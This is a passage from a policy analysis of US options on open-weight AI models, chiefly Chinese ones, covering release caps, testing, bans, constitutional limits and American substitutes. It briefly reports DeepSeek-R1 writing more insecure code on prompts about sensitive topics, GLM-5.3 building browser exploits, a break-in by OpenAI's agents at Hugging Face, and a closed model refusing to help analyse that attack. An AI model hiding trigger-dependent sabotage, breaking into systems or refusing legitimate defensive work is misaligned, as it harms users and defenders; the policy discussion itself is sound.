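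In the example above, suppose the American company may not publish a model scoring more than 10 points above the original 40, while the Chinese developer keeps adding five points to the best public score. The American company publishes a model scoring 50 in round 1 and then has to stop. The Chinese models score 45, 55, 60 and 65. After four rounds, the best public score is 65 instead of 80, because the Chinese developer no longer has new American releases to build on. The cap slows the rise in the best public score even though only the American company observes it, but the score keeps rising.

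Delaying releases slows the pace without changing the final level. If a round takes six months, the four rounds take two years. A three-month wait before each American release would extend that to three years, or four if Chinese developers also waited three months. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 along these lines. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the weights came last. Özcan and colleagues would go further for some advanced models, giving the weights only to verified users with approved purposes.

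A delay is useful only if someone can act on what the tests show. Z.ai went ahead and released a model that CAISI judged the most capable open model at hacking. Officials who ask for a delay should decide beforehand which test results would extend it.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections for open weights. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted tampering far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks. If that holds for the largest models, a company could publish a model that competes with the best Chinese ones in general ability without raising the baseline for biological harm.

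The gpt-oss study gives a reason for caution about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data the company hadn't reduced in this way. The result shows that modest filtering may have no measurable effect, but it doesn't refute the studies of filtering, since halving a dataset is different from removing it. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability.

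Filtering is probably less effective against hacking. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 much of its hacking ability by training it on hacking tasks, so the relevant decision was what to teach the model. General programming skill also carries over to writing exploits, and no developer will filter out programming.

### Whether limits bind only the careful

Many people in the industry think such limits would restrain only the developers and users who obey them. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, expects an American ban to cut off legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad still download the weights. On this view, a careful American company gives up customers and influence without reducing the danger.

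MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement although criminals ignore the law. He also disputes that banned weights would be easy to get. People mostly download weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models into the criminal underground, where ordinary businesses wouldn't use them.

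The comparison with guns is flawed because a gun ban can work by reducing the number of guns, while one surviving copy of a file can supply everybody. MacCarthy is more convincing about hosting, since the largest models need expensive hardware and most people won't go looking for a server abroad. Restricting hosting would deter casual criminals, but would do much less against organised groups and nothing against foreign intelligence services.

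MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach developers and data centres abroad. But the objection also leaves out the fact that careful developers help raise the baseline themselves. In the four-round example, the American company's restraint lowered the final public score by 15 points, even though the Chinese developer had accepted no limit. Restraint lowers the score only when the American model would otherwise have been the best available. As long as American open models trail the Chinese ones, a limit on most American releases would mainly burden American developers.

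A sensible threshold would therefore be stricter when an American company's model is more capable than those already public. Before publication, an outside tester would remove the model's safeguards and measure its ability to cause a short list of harms. If the model crossed an absolute limit, the company would keep the weights private. If it was clearly less capable than a public model on every harm, the company could publish at once. If it would become the most capable open model on any of them, the company would give defenders access first and publish later, and the release would count towards the cumulative cap.

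## Deciding whether to restrict Chinese models at home

An American release threshold can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the United States can limit who uses that model within its borders. As of early December 2026, it had placed no general restriction on private companies downloading Chinese weights and building products on them. Officials had floated measures ranging from a notice on a company's website to a declaration of national emergency.

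### Four concerns that call for different measures

Some officials worry that when someone uses a Chinese company's app or API, their prompts go to that company's servers, where the Chinese government may be able to demand them. Downloaded weights don't create this risk if they run on a computer in the United States, as Airbnb's customised Qwen models do. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), even two House committees that want fewer Chinese models in American products accept that running them this way substantially reduces the danger. A government worried only about data can therefore restrict Chinese apps and APIs without restricting the weights.

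Running a model in the United States doesn't help if the problem is in the model itself. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Daniel Remler, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with a severe security flaw when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20 programs in 100 normally had such a flaw, as many as 30 would have one with these prompts. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said the effect appeared when the model was told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs.

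That pattern could be an accidental result of training the model to avoid political subjects, or it could be deliberate. The remedy in either case is testing, but testers have to guess which prompts trigger the bad behaviour, so a clean result offers limited reassurance.

Commercial dependence is a different problem, because even a safe model can cause it. A company that builds on Kimi may find it expensive to switch if Moonshot raises its prices or stops publishing its models. Testing the model won't help that company, but a good American substitute would.

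A ban on business use does nothing to stop criminals, who can download the same models. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring companies such as Airbnb from using Qwen would not have made that attack any harder.

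### The options, from mild to severe

| Measure | What it could stop | Who bears the cost | Can officials enforce it against a downloaded file? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of origin | Customers using a Chinese model without knowing it | Companies that use the models | Partly, if companies know and admit what they run |
| Security testing | Use of models with flaws that tests can find | Taxpayers, or developers if a law makes them pay | Testers can examine the file, but users can ignore the results |
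| Procurement ban | Chinese models in government systems and contract work | Agencies and contractors | Mostly, through contracts and audits |
| Limits in critical infrastructure | Faulty or compromised models in power, water and similar systems | Operators and their customers | Partly, through inspections |
| Liability for hosts | Careless hosting by cloud companies | Hosts, then their customers | Only where a company runs the file for others |
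| Entity List | American exports to the developer | The developer and its American suppliers | No |
| Sanctions | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | The developer and its American customers | Hardly, since a free download involves no payment |
| General ban | Open use by law-abiding businesses | Every business that uses the models | Against visible businesses, but not against private users or criminals |

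The Entity List restricts American exports to the organisations on it, but doesn't forbid Americans to use what those organisations make. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu, but Remler notes that two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models. Listing a developer may make it harder for the company to get chips, which would affect its future models but not those already on American servers.

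Sanctions that block payments would affect some models more than others. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. A large American host couldn't lawfully sign that agreement if the Treasury had blocked dealings with Moonshot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no such condition, so hosts wouldn't owe a payment that sanctions could block.

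If hosts were liable, a cloud company could have to pay for harm it should have prevented. At present, customers bear most of the risk. Microsoft states in documentation quoted by Remler that models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Liability would give hosts a reason to test these models, but a host that feared lawsuits might drop every Chinese model. Its customers could then download the weights and run the models themselves, if they could afford the hardware.

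### The House committees' case for restrictions

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined, among other questions, whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

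The report makes five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and performance, and lack a competitive American alternative.
3. Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell them training data.
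4. The Chinese state uses open releases to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The company evidence supports the first two findings well. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that a Qwen-based assistant at Airbnb handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and that another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so figures for spending on Chinese developers would not have revealed this use. Three companies can show how Chinese models get into American products but not how often this happens, and the committees call the cases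 illustrative.

The fourth finding is less certain. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they point to state funds and subsidised computing power. Chinese policy does favour open models, but Alibaba's and Z.ai's changes in strategy look more like commercial decisions than obedience to a state plan.

The committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing. IANS reports that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and that major American companies use some of the model families the army wants. This is evidence that the models are useful to China's army, but not that a copy run by an American company is unsafe. The army would have the models whether or not American companies used them.

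The report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups:

- build an American alternative;
- know what is running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on those who illicitly extract abilities from American models;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

The chairmen want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, to find out which models are in use. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a supporter, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to keep ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

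### Whether Chinese models resemble Huawei equipment

The chairmen's main historical argument concerns Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about their products in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying them because they were affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The chairmen think AI could be worse because a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product without revealing its origin.

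They are right that models are harder to trace. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

Chinese models are easier to remove than Huawei equipment. A company can replace a model by loading a different file and repeating the tests and adjustments it made for the old one, whereas replacing a Huawei radio requires buying a new one and sending someone up a tower to install it. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could abandon most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in sounding flexible, and other companies may depend more heavily on one model, but its account doesn't suggest that removal would require a multi-billion-dollar national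 program.

A supplier also has less power over an open model than over a phone network. The network needs updates from its manufacturer, which could use them to interfere. Moonshot can't access, alter or switch off a copy of Kimi K3 on someone else's server. Users may still rely on Moonshot for the next version, and it can charge more for that, but this is a much milder form of dependence. The Huawei comparison works better for a Chinese API, because the supplier keeps control of the model.

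### What governments have done so far

The mildest option, mandatory disclosure, is under discussion. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They wanted to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb replied that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

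Congress has several bills to choose from. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in June 2025, would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to MeriTalk. It has exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. Moolenaar was still recommending a federal ban in November 2026, which suggests that no government-wide ban was in force. A narrower rule in the defence act passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

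Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, concerns distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April 2026, and it would publicly list offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

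If Congress acts quickly, it will most likely use this year's defence bill, because it passes one every year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to it, and that the full text could appear within days. Those three bills cover exports to China, not Americans' use of Chinese models.

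The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia acted earlier, barring DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Such bans are a sensible way to handle data sent through an app, but they leave private companies free to run the weights.

### The argument over a ban

In late July, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public dispute. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face, DoorDash and other signatories responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They argue that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, strengthen competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They concede that modified copies are difficult to trace, but ask the government to avoid "premature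 restrictions".

The letter makes a good argument against restricting open weights in general, but it never mentions China or addresses whether a model from a company under Chinese jurisdiction deserves extra scrutiny. Many signatories also profit from open models by hosting them, selling chips to run them, or using them in place of more expensive ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't sign but also opposed a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether American businesses use that government's models doesn't affect that risk, and the most dangerous model might be one that nobody outside the Chinese army ever sees. His second fear is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban wouldn't help there either, because "bad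 actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A ban on Chinese models would probably bring customers to Anthropic, which makes his opposition to one more credible. But the chip controls and the action against distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

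In Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Mark MacCarthy reads Anthropic's position as an indirect way to eliminate its open rivals through unproven accusations of distillation. Moonshot denies the accusation over K3, and MacCarthy quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. But Amodei asked for measures to deter distillation and explicitly rejected a blanket ban. MacCarthy's worry is fairer as a warning about how officials might use sanctions than as a description of what Amodei proposed.

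MacCarthy would let a model from any country onto the American market once it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Officials could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. He points out that China could hardly object, since it makes developers submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Companies that suspect theft could go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country.

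Remler also starts from testing, but expects it to lead to restrictions on Chinese models. He wants the government to publish test results quickly. He says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation. The results would inform voluntary standards, which cloud companies and corporate buyers could adopt before the government wrote them into its contracts. He thinks a label saying that a product uses a Chinese model would be meaningless without public tests.

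He would next use the Commerce Department's ICTS programme, which covers foreign communications technology, to stop American firms from hosting certain Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. He cites two precedents. In 2024 Commerce banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a category of technology in Chinese and Russian connected cars.

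Remler and MacCarthy disagree mainly over whether a developer's nationality should count against a model that passes the tests. The Kaspersky case supports Remler only in part, because antivirus software has deep access to a customer's computer and receives constant updates from its maker, whereas downloaded weights have no connection to their developer. The case is a strong argument for restricting Chinese APIs but a weaker one for restricting downloaded weights.

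The Chinese government rejects the effort. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the congressional inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about costs, since price is a major reason those companies chose Chinese models.

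A general ban could also hurt security. MacCarthy describes how Hugging Face, while responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents, asked a closed American model to analyse the attack. The model refused, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects the right to receive information, including information from abroad, as well as the right to publish it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A company facing a ban on Chinese model weights would probably rely on that case.

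The government would reply that weights are machinery, not speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are long lists of numbers that people don't read for ideas, so the court's reasoning may not extend to them, but the question is unsettled.

Even if weights count as speech, whether a restriction survives in court would depend heavily on the government's reason for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying on the government's concern about data collection. That reasoning would help defend limits on Chinese apps and APIs, but it would do little to defend a ban on weights that run on American servers and send no data to China. A ban intended to keep out Chinese propaganda would be even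 harder to defend.

This is a problem for Remler, whose proposed standards would measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A federal agency can refuse to buy a chatbot that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre, but forbidding private companies to use it for that reason would be viewpoint discrimination, which courts rarely allow. Insecure code is a much safer ground for a binding rule. A disclosure requirement should also be fairly easy to defend if limited to plain facts, such as which company trained the model.

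Restrictions based on emergency powers could also be challenged in court. MacCarthy reports that officials considered using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners but exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The ICTS programme draws on the same act, so a company could raise the same objection there. Congress could avoid that objection by passing a specific law, though the First Amendment would still apply.

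### Restrictions that fit the concerns

Limits on particular uses are easier to justify than a general ban. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure should not send sensitive data to Chinese servers. They should also require suppliers to list the models in their products, so that they know which risks they need to manage. A confidential list would inform them as well as a public notice would, and would give suppliers less reason to hide what they use.

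Officials could bar Chinese models from sensitive systems unless they had passed tests for the specific job, and allow waivers where replacing a model would take months. A contractor shouldn't have to stop using Qwen to summarise public documents because another office found it unsafe for writing code that controls a power station. Businesses without sensitive systems could consult published test results and decide for themselves. Officials could at least require cloud companies to tell customers which models they have tested, which would cost the companies much less than being liable for everything a customer does.

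None of these measures would protect anyone from criminals. If officials present a ban on business use as a defence against hacking, they may use up money and political support that could have gone to chip controls, release testing or better computer security.

### If new Chinese weights stop arriving

MOFCOM's October draft would still let Chinese companies sell access to their newest models. If they stopped publishing weights and only sold access, an American business that wanted one of those models would generally have to use a server the developer controlled. Limits on sending sensitive data to China would then matter more than they do now.

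Restrictions would also be easier to enforce if the models were closed. An API customer usually has an account, pays bills and sends traffic to a known company, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it without doing any of these. Sanctions would have more effect for the same reason. Testing would become harder because CAISI couldn't examine the weights, and a developer could change the model the day after the test. Agencies would need to repeat their tests regularly and treat each result as temporary.

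Procurement limits and lists of models would remain useful for years, because the old weights would still be inside American products. Companies could keep running them but might not receive fixed versions, so someone would need to know which products contained them when a flaw was found. Restrictions on hosting would gradually lose their purpose as customers moved to newer models from other countries.

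## Supplying open models from the United States and its allies

Companies choose Chinese open models mainly for their price, control over their own systems and the ability to customise a model. If officials ban those models without a good substitute, companies will pay more or look for ways around the rule. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. In its account, Americans got higher prices and less choice, while Chinese carmakers expanded abroad. Brookings would prefer that American companies build better open models, because people adopt the best model they can get, wherever it comes from.

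A lower-scoring model may suit a business better than the top-scoring one. In *America’s AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*, Hsu expects developers to pick whatever is available, cheap, and easy to modify and deploy. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that organisations want to keep the knowledge they build into a customised model.

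Some customers also want to know what went into a model. According to Fortune (2026), Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said that people who serve vulnerable communities won't use a system they don't trust. But when Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An American developer that published such an account would have an advantage that doesn't depend on test scores.

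### Western open models in December 2026

Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scores 323 on the index that Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. Closed models reached Ergo's level 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights.

The gap varies with the kind of work. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with a dozen other models, including these:

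| Model | Developer | Professional work (GDPval-AA) | Business automation (AutomationBench-AA) | Coding (DeepSWE) | Very long tasks (Amazon's internal test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 89.0 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 87.4 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 86.2 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 86.3 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 1.2 |
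| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 78.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 86.7 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 84.4 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

The automation scores come from an independent leaderboard, while Amazon ran the other three tests itself. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's internal tests, but Kimi won eight of the nine public ones. The public results agree with Raschka's ranking and deserve more weight, since nobody outside Amazon can check the internal ones. A business that wants an American substitute for Kimi now has one that comes close on everyday work, whereas before December it would have had to accept a much weaker model.

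Meta had been moving away from open releases, but it partly reversed course on 15 October when it introduced Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Ergo overtook it within seven weeks. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but limits some commercial uses. Like ByteDance, Meta now publishes only its weaker models. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed for security and performance reasons.

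OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) put the larger one about level with OpenAI's o4-mini at reasoning and noted that it runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. Both are still useful for small jobs on limited hardware, but they are old. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given in October, includes a timeline of key open releases on which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry. All four entries for 2026 come from Z.ai or Moonshot.

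Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra does badly on most of the tests in the table. But Lambert notes that Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, so researchers can learn more from them than from a stronger model whose data is secret.

Amazon, Meta and Nvidia earn their money from products other than open models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a preview version of Ergo that runs on Amazon's own chips and generates text about five times as fast as the standard service. Amazon can afford to give the weights away if enough customers rent its computers to run them. It could change that arrangement as quickly as Alibaba changed its own with Qwen 3.6, so American supply also depends on commercial decisions that officials don't control.

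Start-ups such as Reflection and Poolside depend more directly on open models. Brookings says investors have put far less money into companies like these than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What governments can pay for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models but let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. According to the plan, start-ups and academics often have to sign long, expensive contracts to get large amounts of computing power. It called for a better market in computing power and more work on the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers, data and models for American researchers.

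Shared computing is expensive at a useful scale. The federal task force that designed the research resource estimated in 2023 that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That money would be spread across many research projects, so it wouldn't fund a rival to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could pay for small, specialised models and for training the people who would build a rival.

Direct grants have been smaller. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, for fully open AI models for science. A single leading model can cost more than that, so a public programme on this scale can't keep up with Moonshot's releases.

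Amazon and Meta already pay for large general models, so public money would achieve more in areas they have little reason to fund, such as models for languages with few speakers, training data that can be published, and research on safeguards that survive tampering. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants safer open-weight models to become a national priority, and the research on safeguards would contribute most to that goal.

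Procurement could cost much less. Agencies have to buy AI services anyway, so the extra expense is only the difference in price between an American open model and what they would otherwise have bought. On Amazon's internal software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi K3.1 Pro $1.58. If outside tests confirm this, preferring Ergo to Kimi would save money on that kind of work. Agencies could also require contractors to hand over any customised weights, so that the government could later move the model to another host.

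The US government also wants to sell American AI abroad. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). These packages bundle the chips, models and other technology a country needs. Hsu proposes that the government encourage developers to tune their open models for American and allied chips, since Chinese developers are already adapting theirs to Huawei's.

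### Whether open models discourage frontier spending

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks open-weight models threaten investment in better ones, because a company won't spend billions on a frontier model if a free one soon takes away its customers. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. He also predicted that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

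This example uses invented figures to show how the lag could affect such an investment. Suppose a closed model costs $2 billion to train and stays in use for a year. Before subtracting training costs, it earns $400 million a month until an open model matches it, and $100 million a month after that.

- With a lag of six months, it earns $3 billion in total, a profit of $1 billion.
- With a lag of two months, it earns $1.8 billion, a loss of $200 million.

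In this example, a company that expected the shorter lag wouldn't build the model. But this assumes the early income stays fixed. Nathan Lambert observes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that many people still pay for them although open models have improved. If those tasks raised the early income to $600 million a month, the model with the two-month lag would make a $200 million profit.

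*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a reply on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, says both of Ball's claims rest on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. It argues for a mix of open and proprietary models, partly so that defensive tools spread widely. Brookings supports the commercial side of this view by pointing to Linux and Android, free systems on which companies have built very profitable products. Brookings partly concedes a weakness in the comparison. Many contributors can improve Linux a little at a time, but someone has to find hundreds of millions of dollars for each new frontier model.

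Ball's employer sells closed models and would gain if officials accepted the argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Ball as personally supportive of open models. The incentive problem exists, but nobody in this dispute has shown how large it is.

Ball's argument also gives little reason to discourage American open models while better Chinese ones are free. Ergo came out after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored lower, so it didn't shorten the time that any closed model had the market to itself, though it may have pushed prices down a little further. The argument would apply more strongly to a subsidy for open models that beat every Chinese one, because the American government would then be paying to shorten that time.

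### Allies and poorer countries

Many governments want control over the AI their countries depend on, which they call AI sovereignty. Holding a model's weights gives them part of that control. A ministry can keep its data at home, adapt the model to local law and language, and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier, but it still needs engineers and computers to run it. theCUBE Research, which gives open weights eight out of ten for operational control, warns that a country without the staff to run a model will end up handing control to an outside service again.

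The access cut of June 2026 made the risk of relying on someone else's servers much easier to imagine. Within days, Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean developer Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as it could (Fortune, 2026). South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would protect it against trouble at Anthropic but not against another order from Washington.

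South Korea is still far from self-reliant, because its developers build on Chinese models far more often than on Korean ones. If Moonshot and Alibaba stopped publishing open models, those developers could keep what they had built, but they would eventually have to move to a new base model and repeat much of their customisation and testing.

Europe has its own supplier, Mistral, but its latest large model is well behind Ergo and Kimi on automation and coding in the table. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's weights, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. The Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation, cautions that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. The same is true of adopting American models, so European governments would be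 safer if their systems could switch between at least two base models from different countries.

Small models often matter more in poorer countries, because few organisations there can afford the hardware for a large one. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Users like these would lose little if China withheld only its flagship models, but more if it also stopped releasing small ones, since large American companies have few commercial reasons to serve them.

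China presents open models as a global public good, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that they are a sales strategy in which China gives the weights away and then sells the technology around them, much as Huawei did with telecoms. These descriptions can both be accurate. For example, a health service in Kenya gets a useful model for free, and Alibaba may later sell it cloud computing. But the weights also run on American chips and other companies' servers, so the health service becomes dependent on China only if it buys the surrounding technology there too.

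If China's flagship models closed tomorrow, users who had to rely on a model at Ergo's level would immediately lose only about three months of progress in general ability. The loss would grow if Amazon and Meta then published models less often, which they might do with fewer rivals to match.

Foreign users might also struggle to get access to closed Chinese models. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. Without published weights, a business in Jakarta would be competing with Moonshot's customers in China for the same scarce chips.

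American open weights would ease the fear that arose in June better than any promise about API access, because Washington can't switch off a copy in someone else's data centre. NTIA wrote in 2024 that available weights could strengthen cooperation with allies and deepen ties with developing countries. The new export packages should therefore include weights that the buyer keeps. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises a warning from Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, that many countries want to define sovereignty for themselves. Some of them would see a closed bundle of American chips, models and cloud services as the kind of dependence they are trying to escape.

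### Good enough to sell, weak enough to publish

An American model that replaces GLM-5.3 might have to match its programming skill, which is also what makes it dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Meta has faced this problem too. *Consensus Drift* quotes a judgement that an earlier Meta model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form.

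Most businesses don't need a model that can do this. Airbnb uses its Chinese models to answer guests and summarise support calls. A developer could aim for work of that kind and try to stay below the dangerous level:

1. List the tasks for which businesses now use Chinese models.
2. For each task, set a floor, the success rate and price at which those businesses would switch.
3. For each serious harm, set a ceiling. Testers should measure the model against it after removing the safeguards and training the model further in the dangerous skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
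4. Publish the weakest model that clears the floors and stays under the ceilings. If no model can do both for some task, sell access to a closed model for that task.

For example, a developer might set a floor of resolving 85% of routine support requests at two cents each. It might also set two ceilings for hacking: no arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, and success in fewer than one in 20 simulated attacks on a company network. Kimi K3 stayed within the first ceiling in the British and American tests, so strong general ability doesn't always come with the most dangerous exploit-writing skills. But K3 would probably exceed the second, since it completed one of its ten simulated attacks even without extra training in hacking.

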